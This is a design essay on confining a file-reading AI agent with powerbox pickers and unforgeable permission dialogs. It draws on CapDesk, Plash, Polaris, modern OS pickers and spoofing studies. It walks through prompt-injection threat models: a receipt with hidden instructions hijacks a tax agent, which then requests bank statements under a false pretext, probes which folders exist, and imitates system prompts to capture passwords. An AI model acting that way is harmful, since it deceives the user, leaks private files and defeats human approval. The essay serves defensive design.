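A blank folder picker needs more care than a blank file picker. In Seaborn's design, an application may suggest a starting folder for the picker but can't specify a default path to open. This is fairly safe for files, because the person still has to select one. But in many folder pickers, pressing "Choose" straight away selects the folder that is already open. The powerbox should decide where the picker starts and keep the button inactive until the person clicks a folder.

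Preselecting the agent's suggestion brings back most of the weakness of a yes-or-no question. It can also leak information before the taxpayer has granted anything. A confined agent doesn't know which folders exist, but it can suggest names and see how the powerbox responds. If the powerbox reports an error for a missing folder and opens a picker for a real one, the agent can find out whether the taxpayer has a folder called "Divorce". The powerbox should respond the same way whether or not the folder exists.

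A safer compromise is to let the agent describe what it needs, for example "receipts from 2025". The powerbox searches with its own rights and shows the taxpayer the matches, with none selected. The agent sees neither the matches nor how many there were. An attacker can steer the search by describing bank statements, but the taxpayer then sees a list of bank statements, and the agent gets one only if the taxpayer picks it.

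In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 69.2% said the same of permission to delete files. Many people might therefore reject a suggestion that looked out of place. But 57.0% were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and a compromised agent keeps its name and vendor. The study also found that some practitioners approve requests by default. When these people see a preselected picker or a plain approval prompt, an attacker gets whatever it offers, but a blank picker still requires them to choose something.

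### The receipts folder and the message

Suppose the taxpayer drags the receipts folder into the task box. The powerbox creates a read-only facet with a forwarder, sets it to expire in a month and gives the agent the forwarding half. Hidden text in one of the receipts then takes control of the agent, which asks for a second folder because "bank interest has to be declared", as a real tax return may require. The powerbox opens a blank picker, and the taxpayer, convinced by this reason, picks the bank statements. Every part of the mechanism has worked correctly, but an agent following the attacker's instructions can now read the statements. The designation shows that the taxpayer chose this folder, but not that the agent's reason was true. To keep the statements from leaving the computer, the system has to limit where the agent can send data.

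The taxpayer can choose the message's recipient in the same way. The powerbox opens the address book, the taxpayer picks the accountant, and the agent receives a mail handle for that address, valid for one message. In the phone example, the taxpayer had to notice an unfamiliar address on the approval card. Here the agent never supplies the address, so the hidden instructions cannot change it.

The taxpayer can't pick the text from a list, because the agent is still writing it. A compromised agent could use its handle to send the accountant false figures or all of the bank statements. The taxpayer therefore has to approve the finished message, and the mediator has to show that message accurately and send it unchanged. People do seem to want to approve actions like this. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they gave it a lot of freedom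 for low-stakes work but demanded confirmation for irreversible actions that other people could see.

Putting mail behind a powerbox has proved difficult. Yee described mail handles in 2004, but Sandstorm's *Security practices* (2021) notes that the platform still allowed limited direct mail traffic for email apps because its powerbox didn't yet support email. A designer whose mail system has no such handles can get a similar effect from the gateway that holds the mail password. The gateway records the accountant's address when the taxpayer picks it, accepts one message for that address and refuses everything else.

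## The powerbox from CapDesk to present-day file pickers

Engineers have been building powerboxes since about 2002 with much the same aim, to give a program only the file its user picks. They disagreed about how much existing software to give up to achieve this. The first design needed new programs written in a new language. Later ones confined programs that people already used, and anyone who fits a powerbox around an agent today will face many of the same difficulties.

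### CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser

CapDesk was a desktop for launching programs and opening files. Its developers wrote it in E, a programming language in which code can act only on objects it holds a reference to, so every reference works as a capability. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) explains the problem CapDesk was meant to solve. Most sandboxes of the time took a fixed list of rights when a program started, but nobody can write an exact list in advance, because what a program needs changes as it runs. Some sandboxes let the user add rights later, but this led to a stream of security dialogs. CapDesk instead worked out the rights from what the user did anyway. When the user opened a file by double-clicking it, selecting it in a dialog or dragging it onto a program, CapDesk also gave the program access to that file.

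Programs need some rights before the user picks anything. A mail program needs its mail server whenever it runs, so the user would grant that connection once, in the program's settings. The developers of a later system, Polaris, called this starting set of rights an installation endowment. In *The Powerbox*, NowhereMan (2006) describes a typical endowment as read-only access to the program's own files and libraries, and perhaps one network connection or settings folder. Miller and colleagues consider the mail program the worst case among everyday software, because even the minimum rights it needs are dangerous in combination. The tax agent has the same problem, since it reads private files and sends mail.

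CapDesk could also divide rights inside a program. The program's startup code received everything the user had granted and passed each part only what it needed, so an encryption library never got the address book. For example, the DarpaBrowser, a web browser written for CapDesk, could use a renderer (the part that turns a page's code into a picture) from an untrusted author without giving it the browser's own rights. The browser could also launch a downloaded program with only the access the user's later actions gave it.

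All of this depended on CapDesk, which ran under the user's account with all of the user's rights. A flaw in CapDesk exposed everything, and so did any ordinary program the user started outside it. Miller and colleagues describe the DarpaBrowser as a proof of concept, not yet a practical browser.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a security review of E, CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser (Miller 2006, *Robust Composition*). David Wagner and Dean Tribble carried it out. In their conclusion, quoted on the E project's website, ERights, they called the browser exercise "at or beyond the state of the art in security" and suspected that its purpose was to find the limits of what anyone could achieve. They thought E made it easier to build boundaries between components that distrust each other. They called the experiment a real success but wrote that many questions remained open, so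 the review is stronger evidence for the approach than for the program. The review wasn't fully independent, because Tribble also worked on E and wrote a parser that became part of its distribution.

The code is probably still available. In *Using capabilities* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, Miller wrote that both programs should be in the E distribution.

### Yee's principles

CapDesk largely follows a set of design principles by Ka-Ping Yee, according to ERights. Yee and Miriam Walker had begun with seven principles in a draft design for a secure interface. Yee (2002), in *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems*, lists ten:

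- Path of least resistance: the most natural way to do a task is also the safest.
- Appropriate boundaries: the system separates objects and actions where the difference matters to the user.
- Explicit authorization: another party gets the user's rights only through an action that the user understands as granting them.
- Visibility: the user can easily review who holds which rights.
- Revocability: the user can easily take rights back wherever that is possible.
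- Expected ability: the interface doesn't suggest that the user can do something they can't.
- Trusted path: the user has a faithful channel, which nobody can fake, to whatever manages rights on their behalf.
- Identifiability: different objects and actions look different, and no program can disguise one as another.
- Expressiveness: the user can describe a safe policy in terms that fit their goals.
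- Clarity: the user can see what an action will do before taking it.

Identifiability matters here as well as the trusted path. A picker that no program can imitate still fails if an attacker can create a folder that looks just like "Receipts" in the list. Clarity corresponds to the condition that a dialog show the real action. The principle of expected ability is easier to overlook. A button labelled "Remove access" violates it if the taxpayer is led to think that the agent will forget the receipts it has already read.

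### Polaris: confining existing Windows programs

Few people would replace all their software to get a safer desktop, so *Polaris* (Stiegler, Karp and colleagues, 2006) applied CapDesk's ideas to ordinary programs on Windows XP. The HP Labs prototype created a separate Windows account for each program it confined, starting with almost no rights. When the user opened a spreadsheet, by double-clicking it or through the open dialog, Polaris gave the confined copy of Excel access to that one file.

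This required no changes to Excel, the spreadsheet or Windows. Windows only had to enforce its existing access control lists, which record which accounts may open each file. Stiegler and colleagues argue that the protection was good enough to make security dialogs unnecessary. Miller and colleagues report that people using Polaris regularly left macros (small programs embedded in documents) switched on. Both accounts come from people who worked on Polaris, and neither includes how many attacks it stopped.

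Polaris could confine Excel as a whole but couldn't divide rights within it, so every macro and library could use any file the user had opened in Excel. The same applies to an agent with third-party add-ons. If the operating system gives the whole program access to the receipts folder, the image generator that copies login keys can read the receipts too. Keeping the receipts from the image generator requires either a program that divides its own rights, as caplets could, or a separate sandbox for each add-on.

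A user who ran into trouble could also open the file in the normal, unconfined version of the program. This kept people working, but a virus in that version had all the user's rights. A "Run without sandbox" button on an agent has the same effect, and an attacker who compromises the agent has an incentive to cause errors that make people press it.

The isolation also had weaknesses. Separate accounts protect files, but they don't by themselves stop one program from interfering with another's windows. Shostack, in *Cool Tech At RSA*, liked the system but pointed to a discussion of attacks on it. He suggested that other Windows mechanisms might prevent them, such as jobs or window stations, which can limit how programs interact through a shared desktop.

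### Plash and the dialog that programs thought they owned

Plash, short for Principle of Least Authority Shell, did a similar job on Linux. Mark Seaborn's first version was a command shell in which typing a file's name after a program's name gave that program access to the file. He then added powerboxes for graphical programs. The text editor Emacs was easy to adapt because it asks for file names through a single function, which Seaborn replaced with one that called the powerbox.

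Gtk, the toolkit that many Linux programs use for their windows and menus, was much harder. Seaborn wanted a program to send a request to a trusted process, wait, and receive the user's choice. File dialogs in Windows and a rival toolkit, Qt, already worked this way, but Gtk's file dialog was a widget, a part of the program's own interface like a button or a text box. It inherited all of Gtk's window and widget operations, and a program could use any of them while the dialog was on screen. Once the dialog moved to another process, the program no longer had a widget to operate on.

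He first considered giving the program a dummy window that would never appear. In the version he released a month later (Seaborn 2005, *Announce*), a small library, loaded before Gtk's own code, replaced the dialog with an object that was no longer a widget. Most of the old operations did nothing. The library intercepted the call that normally made the dialog visible and sent the request to the powerbox instead.

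In limited testing, Seaborn's replacement dialog worked with Leafpad, a simple text editor, but had problems with Gnumeric, the spreadsheet program he had used to explain why powerboxes were needed. Gnumeric relied on notifications that the replacement didn't yet send. His example command for Leafpad also gave the program access to the X11 display. With that access, a program could send key presses to the powerbox, a weakness Seaborn had described himself.

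Gtk later removed the obstacle by adding a file chooser, *GtkFileChooserNative*, that isn't a widget and can hand the work to a process outside the program. Developers who switch to it give up control over the open dialog, but their programs can then work with a powerbox. Designers of agent tools can avoid this migration by making "ask the user for a file" a single request with a single answer from the start.

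### What a program loses with its dialog

*Sandbox Utils*, a set of experimental tools from 2014, moved Gtk's file dialog into a trusted process and was meant to restore what programs lost in the move. *Sandbox Utils and the Cranky File Chooser Dialog* explains that a program sets up the dialog before it appears and can then only cancel it, bring it to the front or close it. The program therefore can't swap the selected file just before the user presses "Open".

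A program that set up the dialog could still preselect a file to steal and label the button that grants access "Cancel", which a puzzled user might then click. *Sandbox Utils* therefore allowed only certain fixed labels on that button. An agent's powerbox should set all of its button labels itself.

Some ordinary features turned out to depend on reading files that the user hadn't picked yet:

- Previews. A program used to open each file the user highlighted and draw a small picture of it. The proposed replacement draws the picture in a separate sandbox, which also contains the damage if the drawing code has a bug.
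- Custom filters. A program could supply its own code to decide which files the dialog should list. To run that code on every file in a folder would reveal the folder's contents, so *Sandbox Utils* left custom filters out while planning to bring back simpler ones.
- File endings. A drawing program might add ".png" to whatever name the user typed. The proposed dialog would contain a list of formats and add the ending itself, without showing the name to the program.

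The custom filter matters most for an agent, which might offer to sort the taxpayer's files by relevance. If the agent sees the files to sort them, it learns what the picker was supposed to hide. The powerbox should sort them itself, just as it ran the search for receipts from 2025.

The project's author expected that existing interfaces would break and developers would have to rewrite their programs. He argued that the work would be worthwhile only if the confined version offered developers more than the old one did.

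### Pickers in current systems

Several widely used systems now include a powerbox, though most users know it only as the file dialog. These systems differ most in what the powerbox returns to the application.

| System | What draws the picker | What the program receives | What can last beyond the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's application sandbox on macOS | A separate system process | The file's address, while macOS extends the sandbox to cover that file | A bookmark that the program saves and uses to regain access |
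| Linux desktop portals | A desktop service outside the sandbox | A file address, usually in a special folder that shows only files granted to that program | The grant, which the service records |
| The ordinary file field on a web page | The browser | An object for reading the chosen file, without its full path | Nothing; the user has to pick again |
| The file-handle picker in Chromium-based browsers | The browser | A handle to the file or folder | The handle, though the browser may ask again before the site can use it |
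| Sandstorm | Sandstorm's own page, which surrounds the app's | A token that the app exchanges for a capability | The capability, until the user revokes it |

The macOS sandbox includes a component that Apple calls Powerbox, and Apple has required the sandbox for programs in its Mac App Store since 2012. A program declares in advance whether it needs only to read the files that users select or also to change them. It opens the standard file dialog as usual, and macOS runs the dialog in another process. If the user picks a folder, the program gets access to everything in it.

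macOS returns a file's address and widens the program's sandbox separately, so the address doesn't itself grant access. Suppose the taxpayer opened a bank statement an hour ago for a loan application, in the same program that now runs the tax agent. A receipt with hidden instructions names that statement, the agent asks the program to open it, and macOS allows this because the program already has access. The same kind of mistake occurred in Hardy's compiler. The program can prevent this mistake by keeping a separate list of granted files for each task and checking every request against that task's list. A capability for each task would make the check unnecessary.

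On Linux, portals are services that give sandboxed programs access to files, cameras and other resources after asking the user. *awesome ocap*, a list of capability projects, calls their file chooser "a powerbox-like pattern" and notes that the program receives file addresses. These addresses point to a special folder that keeps the program from reaching the rest of the disk, even if it guesses a file's real location.

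Any web page may be hostile, so browsers let a page open a file picker only after the user has done something on it, such as clicking, and give it no access to the files the user passed over. The file-handle picker also lets a page save changes back to a file. Before the page first writes to a file the user had opened for reading, the browser shows a separate yes-or-no prompt, which brings back some of the weakness that designation avoids.

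These pickers protect the user from the page, but not from software that controls the browser. Automated testing tools can fill in a file field directly, without a picker appearing. If an agent controls the browser through such a tool, a designer should run the browser in the agent's sandbox, where it can upload only the files the taxpayer has already granted.

Sandstorm comes closest to the original idea. Its powerbox lets the user pick an object that belongs to another app, such as a calendar, as well as files. Agents often need this because much of what they work with is in online accounts, not on the disk.

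### Does the extra component make things worse?

A powerbox is one more program with broad rights that attackers can search for flaws. Metzger (2019), in *Privileged File Access from Desktop Applications*, made this objection to a related Linux service, which would let ordinary desktop programs edit system files. He argued that the kernel already opens files and checks access to them, and that a second mechanism adds trusted parts, gives attackers more to attack and makes the system harder to reason about. He recommended real capabilities instead.

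One reply is that a powerbox need only open the chosen file and pass on the file descriptor, since the kernel then handles all the reading and writing. Capsicum, an extension of the FreeBSD operating system, makes such descriptors work as capabilities. Once a program switches itself into capability mode, it can use only the descriptors it already has or later receives, each with its own limits, such as read-only access. In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) listed powerboxes and drag-and-drop among the things that others could build on the system.

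Kernel support can also keep the added code small. Sandboxing the parts of the Chromium browser that process web pages took about 100 lines of code with Capsicum, 560 with the Mac's sandbox and 22,350 on Windows, according to Watson and colleagues. These are the Capsicum developers' own figures, and the sandboxes didn't all protect against the same things, but the range suggests that much of the complexity comes from the operating system.

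Metzger's objection still partly applies to agents. A plain descriptor can't be revoked, so a grant that the taxpayer can withdraw needs a forwarder, which is the second file mechanism he warned against. A reasonable compromise is to pass a descriptor for a single file that the agent needs briefly, and to use a forwarder for folders and long tasks. Both options should be compared with an agent that has all of the taxpayer's rights, where an attacker can use a flaw in any add-on to reach every file without attacking a powerbox.

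In the mailing-list discussion *Anyone aware of this project?*, Raoul Duke (2026) also objects that something still has to decide what the powerbox offers each program and user, and calls a capability system without that part "hand-wavy". On a personal computer, the powerbox can offer whatever the owner may open. But an accounting firm may allow an employee to read a client's file and not to give it to an agent, so it needs a rule that removes such files from the picker. A powerbox therefore reduces the need for written policy but doesn't eliminate it.

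### Recent files and linked files

People expect to reopen yesterday's document from a menu, but a sandboxed program may have stored the document's name and lost the right to open it. *Sandbox Utils* lists recent files among the kinds of access developers want, and Apple's bookmarks provide it by letting a program save its right to open a file. These saved rights accumulate, so a program that has opened 300 documents over a year may be able to reopen all of them, and so may an attacker who takes over the program.

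With an agent, the powerbox itself can keep the list of recent files and show it at the top of the picker. A taxpayer can then reopen last year's return with one click, and the agent has no access to the return before that click.

Some documents also refer to other files. A spreadsheet may take figures from a second spreadsheet, and a film may have its subtitles in a separate file. If the user picks only the first file, the program can't open the rest. macOS lets a program declare that certain files belong together, such as a film and a subtitle file with the same name but a different extension. If the files don't share a name, the user can pick the whole folder or several files at once, or the program can open the picker again for the missing file.

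The powerbox can safely search for a file that a document refers to and show it, as long as the taxpayer still has to select it. Granting access automatically would be more convenient, but an attacker may have written the document. A forged invoice could cite the taxpayer's bank statements as supporting evidence, and an automatic rule would then grant access to them.

### Command-line programs

Command-line programs usually have no file dialog to replace, but Miller and colleagues show that some don't need one. The Unix command *cp* must be able to open any file the user might name, whereas *cat* can copy a file using only what the shell gives it. When a user redirects the input and output of *cat*, the shell opens both files and passes it the open descriptors. *Cat* needs no other access to the file system, though on ordinary Unix it still runs with all of the user's rights.

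Plash extended this to programs that expect file names by granting access to each file named on the command line. Capsicum instead requires a small change to the program, so that it opens its files and then gives up its other rights before processing any data. Adding eight lines to *tcpdump*, a program that displays network traffic, made it limit its own rights before interpreting data that an attacker might have sent.

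Plash's rule was sound because a person typed the command. An agent with a command-line tool writes its own commands, so the same rule would let it grant itself any file by naming it. Its commands should therefore run inside its sandbox, with access only to the files the taxpayer has already granted. If a command fails because a file is missing, the agent can ask the powerbox for it.

### Powerboxes for agents

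The production agents that Wang, Li and Tian surveyed mostly rely on the two methods that Miller and colleagues found inadequate in 2005. Boundaries that the user sets in advance resemble the fixed list of rights, and approvals of individual actions resemble the stream of dialogs. Picking a permitted folder at the start is close to using a powerbox, if something outside the agent draws the picker and enforces the choice. But the agent will often need something else later, and then the user usually has to answer yes or no.

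Among newer designs, Phalanx gives a web page's scripts capabilities for the tools they register, but its dialog asks the user for consent without offering a choice of objects. capOS's *Topics Index* lists a powerbox with a file picker among the standard capabilities for applications, along with per-application storage and a way to share narrower versions of a capability. This service is for applications in general, so agent systems could build on it but would need more than it provides.

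A developer can build much of the rest from existing parts. For the tax agent on a Mac or a Linux desktop, the agent's host program asks the operating system for a folder, and the system's own dialog appears. Once the host has access to the receipts, it should start the agent in a second, tighter sandbox, not in its own process, and make only the receipts folder visible there, read-only. Each add-on that doesn't need the receipts gets a sandbox without them. When the task ends, the host closes these sandboxes and discards any bookmark to the folder.

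In this arrangement the operating system protects the taxpayer's other files from the host, and the host protects them from the agent. Like CapDesk, the host has to be small and carefully written, because an attacker who takes it over can reach every folder the taxpayer has granted for any task. A developer can reduce that risk by starting a new host for each task, so that the one handling the tax return never has access to last month's loan application.

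## Drawing a dialog that the agent cannot imitate

When the tax agent's host program requests the receipts folder, the operating system opens a file dialog, which the taxpayer has to recognise as genuine. The taxpayer can't tell from the dialog's appearance which program drew it, because any program that can open a window can fill that window with the same fonts, icons and buttons.

Like a fake picker, a copied dialog can't get the agent past the mediator, but it can collect a password. It can also mislead the taxpayer. For example, a fake notice that the system has scanned an attachment could make the taxpayer less careful with the genuine prompt that follows.

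### How well copies work

Early web browsers tried to label windows that might be deceptive. According to *JavaScript-Enabled Spoofing Attacks*, Netscape Navigator put the words "untrusted applet" on any window opened by an applet, a small program that came with a web page. But an applet could also draw inside the page, where the browser added no label. It could draw a copy of the browser's password box there and make it move when the user tried to drag it.

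*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested a more elaborate copy, an imitation of Internet Explorer 7 that ran inside a web page, so participants saw one browser window within another. The inner window had its own address bar, a lock icon that opened false certificate details, and a phishing filter that reported no problem. Twenty-seven people each judged 12 websites as real or fraudulent, and 63% accepted the fake windows as real. The figure was the same when the fake window's frame was blue and the rest of the desktop was silver. Most participants found the difference hard to see even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards.

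Only three people rejected all three fake windows. Two of them tried a browser feature that the copy lacked, and the third distrusted every pop-up. A more complete copy might have fooled the first two. The participants also knew they were looking for fakes, so people busy with something else would probably do worse.

Those websites asked for made-up passwords. *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people would give their real ones to a copy of an operating-system dialog. The researchers paid 504 people to review three online games. They secretly ran the third website, which claimed that the game needed new software and drew a Windows or Mac password dialog inside the page. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had typed a real password, wording the questions so that those who had would feel safest admitting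 it. Ninety-five people, nearly one in five, said they had.

The most effective copies imitated the Windows dialog for installing software, and 57 of the 192 people who saw one gave their real password. When the researchers repeated one version with 199 people, 21% did. The copies were visibly flawed, with "User name" spelled as one word and the name left blank, although Windows often fills it in. Only 12 of the 193 people who saw a Mac copy gave their real password, but the researchers had put less work into those copies, so this doesn't show that Mac users are harder to fool.

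Some people who withheld their password had not recognized the dialog as fake. Of the 356 who gave reasons, 173 suspected an attempt to steal the password, and 209 were worried about the software, which supposedly came from the maker of their operating system.

### A secure attention key

If people can't recognize the system's dialog by its appearance, the system needs a signal that other programs can't produce. A secure attention key provides one. Key presses reach the operating system before they reach any program, so the system can reserve one combination for itself, such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows. When someone presses it, Windows replaces whatever is displayed with its own screen, and an agent's window can't receive or block the combination.

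The key works well for logging in, because the person starts the exchange. When an agent requests permission, the mediator has to alert the taxpayer first. It could show a small notice that a request is waiting and ask them to press the key. The agent can copy this notice too, but pressing the key then opens a genuine screen with no such request on it. On Windows, a builder can't simply add permission requests to the Ctrl+Alt+Delete screen, so this design depends on the maker of the operating system, or on a separate device with its own button.

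An attacker's best response is to show a dialog that doesn't ask the user to press the key. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues note that Windows doesn't warn people against entering their password before pressing the key, and that legitimate programs often ask for the password without requiring the key press.

Libonati, McCune and Reiter (2011), in *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism*, studied how well people keep up such a habit. For about four months, 85 students, nearly all from outside computing, logged into a course website. Sixteen of them used an ordinary login. The rest used versions of Bumpy, a system in which a small protected module receives each key press before the possibly infected operating system does. The researchers simulated the following four versions on the course website:

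- In the original design, the student typed "@@" before the password and checked a separate trusted display for the name of the site that would receive it.
- In the challenge design, the display also showed two random digits, which the student had to type after "@@".
- In the design without a display, the student chose a different sequence for each site.
- In the graphical design, the student double-clicked the password field until it turned green, then checked the display.

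The first six weeks had no attacks. After that, about half of the login pages simulated an active attack, in which malicious software interfered with the procedure. In the other logins, the software only recorded what the student typed without protection. Such recording would have captured the whole password in an ordinary login, but students using Bumpy exposed only 3% to 12% of it on average, depending on the design. Under active attack, they exposed 18% to 43%.

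One attack presented a password field with the "@@" sequence already filled in. Students without a display exposed 53% of their password on average, while those with the original or challenge design exposed only 5% or 6%. A likely reason is that the display normally responded when they typed "@@", and this time it hadn't. But when students using the original design typed the sequence themselves and the display failed to respond, they still exposed 32%.

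The researchers then began telling students about each mistake after they logged in. With the challenge design, average exposure under active attack fell from 25% to 4%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant, with fewer than 20 students per design. Copying the digits also made a login take 11.5 seconds instead of 4.4. The students knew to expect attacks and could win up to $150 by protecting their passwords, so the habit would probably be weaker in ordinary use.

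A permission prompt could apply the challenge design by requiring the taxpayer to enter something shown only on the trusted display, such as digits. The agent must not be able to read that display or the taxpayer's reply, or it could copy the digits.

### A separate screen

Windows also protects some prompts by showing them on a separate desktop. In Windows, a desktop is a container for windows, and a program needs rights to a desktop to draw on it, read it or send clicks to it. When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows normally switches to the secure desktop, which ordinary programs can't access, and shows the prompt there over a dimmed picture of the previous screen.

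This protects the genuine prompt from a compromised agent, which can't cover it, capture it or press its buttons. But the agent can still imitate the prompt by displaying a darkened screenshot in a full-screen window with a copy of the prompt on top. Clicking "Yes" on the copy doesn't make Windows grant anything, but if the taxpayer types a password there, the agent gets it.

The agent may not even need to darken the screen. The copies in the experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues left the rest of the screen at normal brightness, because the researchers thought dimming only the web page would look more suspicious. Nearly a third of the people who saw the imitation Windows installation dialog still gave their passwords. The researchers concluded that dimming may not effectively establish a trusted path.

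A designer can also put the agent on a separate desktop. Balfanz and Simon's *WindowBox* used the same Windows mechanism to divide a computer into several desktops, each sealed off from the others. An agent confined to one desktop could draw fake prompts only there. If the mediator showed every genuine prompt on another desktop, the taxpayer could ignore any prompt on the agent's desktop, but they would still have to remember which desktop they were looking at.

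### An area that only the system can draw

Web browsers reserve the top of the window for their own interface. *The Line of Death* (2017) calls the boundary between this area and the page below the "line of death". A page can draw anything below the line but can't cross it. The area above is small, however, and a permission prompt often needs more room. Chrome therefore extended the prompt over the page and added a small pointer that crossed the line, which a page couldn't copy. The article found that Chrome used the pointer inconsistently and left it out of some password dialogs. It also notes that nothing shows users where the line is.

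The line protects only against software that cannot draw above it. An agent that can open windows on the desktop can draw an entire fake browser, including the area above the line. A page can do something similar once the user lets it fill the screen, which is why browsers display a notice when a page goes full-screen.

Other systems apply the idea to the whole desktop. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) describes a window system for EROS, a capability-based research operating system. The window system has fewer than 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth as many as earlier trusted window systems, so people can realistically check all of it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues report that EROS and a similar system, Nitpicker, label each window and dim all windows except the one in use.

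Qubes OS, which runs groups of programs in separate virtual machines, draws a coloured border around every window to show which machine it belongs to. A program can't change this border, but it can draw a second window with a different border inside its own, like the fake browser in the experiment by Jackson and colleagues, so the user has to check the outermost border. By default, Qubes doesn't let these programs fill the screen, because they could then hide the real borders and draw their own.

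The user's account must not have the right to draw the system's label. In *setuid vs. EROS constructor*, a mailing-list message, Shapiro (2005) insists that users must never have the authority to create trusted-path windows. This rule is especially important for agents, because they often run under the user's account and would have that authority too.

Even a label that nobody can forge works only if people check it. Issa, Murray and Ernst (2018), in *In Search of Perfect Users*, describe a desktop where one colour marks public programs and another marks private ones. A user who loses track can type a confidential email into the public browser's address bar, an error they call mode confusion. A taxpayer makes the same mistake by typing a password into the agent's window because the real prompt was there a moment ago.

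### A secret picture or phrase

A system can also prove its identity by showing a secret it shares with the person. The taxpayer picks a photograph during set-up, and every genuine dialog displays it. The agent doesn't know which photograph to draw, so its copies have none or the wrong one.

This assumes that the agent can't see the genuine dialog. An agent that takes screenshots could capture the photograph the first time it appears and put it in every fake dialog it draws afterward. The operating system therefore has to keep the dialog out of screenshots, or show the photograph only on the secure desktop or a second device.

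The taxpayer also has to stop when the photograph is missing. Banks used such pictures on their login pages and told customers not to enter their passwords without them. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether 67 customers of one bank would follow this instruction. They replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, and misspelled "maintenance" in it. Of the 60 people whose responses they could verify, 58 entered the password anyway, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts rather than test accounts.

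Critics of the study pointed out that most participants were students doing set tasks in a university classroom, who may have wanted to finish them. Lee and Bauer (2014), in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, tried to avoid this by having 482 people use an imitation bank from their own computers over several days. In most versions of the study, participants logged in five times to report deposits, which they received as payment. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced their security image, and 73% still entered their password.

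Lee and Bauer also discuss a study by Herzberg and Margulies in which about 60% of users detected fake login pages that lacked the picture. Its participants were taking computer science courses and could earn extra marks for spotting attacks, and the researchers excluded the 26% who didn't cooperate. Herzberg and Margulies credited their result to making users click on the picture before logging in. But in Lee and Bauer's own study, features that made the picture more noticeable, such as requiring a click, didn't necessarily stop people from logging in when it was missing, although making the picture blink did help.

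### Why people miss what isn't there

People did badly in these experiments whenever safety depended on noticing that something was missing. Before removing the picture, Schechter and colleagues had removed the signs of an encrypted connection, and all 63 people whose responses they could verify entered their passwords. Visible warnings worked better, and 27 of 57 people withheld their passwords when a full-page warning replaced the login page. The participants had already seen the other clues, so it's unclear from this study how much of this was due to the warning itself. In Jackson and colleagues' experiment, people accepted websites with deceptively similar addresses 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time with one.

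One reason people dismiss missing items is that they usually have an innocent explanation. Programs change after updates, pictures fail to load and websites close for maintenance. Libonati and colleagues designed their attacks to resemble such ordinary changes, and concluded that many people can't tell the attacks from the real thing without training.

Training can backfire too. Jackson and colleagues had one group read the browser's help text, which described a green address bar for verified businesses as well as the phishing filter. This group accepted more fake browser windows than the group that saw no green bars. Several of its members expected the filter to warn them about every fraudulent page, so they assumed that a page without a warning was safe. An agent's mediator creates the same risk if it marks some requests as suspicious and leaves the rest unmarked.

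On a web standards mailing list, Staikos (2007), a developer of the KDE desktop for Linux, responded to Jackson's study by arguing that only an interface each user can customise could defeat copied windows, unless users examine every window closely. The experiment offers little support for customising colours, since the wrong frame colour made no difference, though nobody had told the participants to look for it. A photograph would be more distinctive, but the bank studies suggest that many people would carry on even if it were missing.

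Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest combining a secure attention key with a secret picture. The taxpayer would press the key and expect to see the picture. If a dialog appeared without the picture, they could press the key again to check whether the dialog was real. Nobody has shown that people would keep doing this, and a short study couldn't show it, because such habits form over months. The researchers also argue that a trusted path for passwords will fail as long as the system lets programs ask for the same passwords elsewhere.

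For permission prompts, a designer can avoid much of the problem by making the trusted path the only way to approve an action. Answering a fake prompt then does nothing, so the taxpayer doesn't have to notice that the picture is missing.

### What current systems offer

Windows, macOS and the main browsers all separate some genuine prompts from ordinary programs, but none lets users recognise every genuine prompt. The table assumes that the agent can open windows on the desktop and that the system uses its default settings.

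| Prompt | Where the system draws it | What the agent can still copy |
|---|---|---|
| Windows request for administrator rights | On the secure desktop | The whole screen, in a full-screen window |
| Windows request for a password from another program | In a window on the ordinary desktop | The window |
| macOS request for a password | In a window on the ordinary desktop | The window |
| Browser permission prompt | Next to the address bar, partly over the page | The whole browser window |
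| Any window in Qubes OS | Inside a border that the system controls | Everything inside the border |

Windows still has its secure attention key, but home computers don't normally require it for signing in, so many people never get into the habit of pressing it. An organisation can set Windows to require the key before people enter a password for administrator rights, but it can't easily stop other programs from asking for the same password in their own windows.

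macOS has no comparable key. Oakley (2025), in *How to Recognize a Genuine Mac Password Request*, explains that genuine requests come from the macOS security system and not from the app that needs the password. He considers Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, by far the best way to authenticate. A fake window can ask for a finger, but the reader doesn't pass the fingerprint to programs, so the agent gets nothing it can use later. Many Macs lack the reader, and macOS still asks for a password at times. A real fingerprint request can also mislead the user if it names the wrong program.

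Malwarebytes' *A new kind of Apple phishing scam* recommends a habit that needs no special hardware. If a window asks for the password to an online account, the user should cancel it and enter the password in the system's settings instead. Like a secure attention key, this has the user start from a place they know. Malwarebytes admits that it doesn't always work, because an installer may ask for a password that the user can't enter anywhere else.

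Jackson and colleagues found that the green address bar, which showed a site's verified company name, didn't help people detect fake windows or deceptive addresses. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the company name to a panel that users have to open.

### Chat windows and terminals

Many agents ask for permission in a chat window or a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The agent's messages and the host program's questions appear in the same column, often in the same font, so a compromised agent can write a message that looks like the host's question. To stop this from working, the host has to separate the two on the screen and accept answers only in a designated place.

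The simplest way to prevent imitation is to reserve part of the window for the host. The host displays the agent's messages in one area and its own questions in a strip that the messages can't cover. The strip should always be visible and say "No request waiting" when there is no request, so that a fake question appears next to a line that contradicts it. Some people will still overlook the strip, so the host should accept approval only from controls in the strip and treat a "yes" typed into the chat as an ordinary message to the agent.

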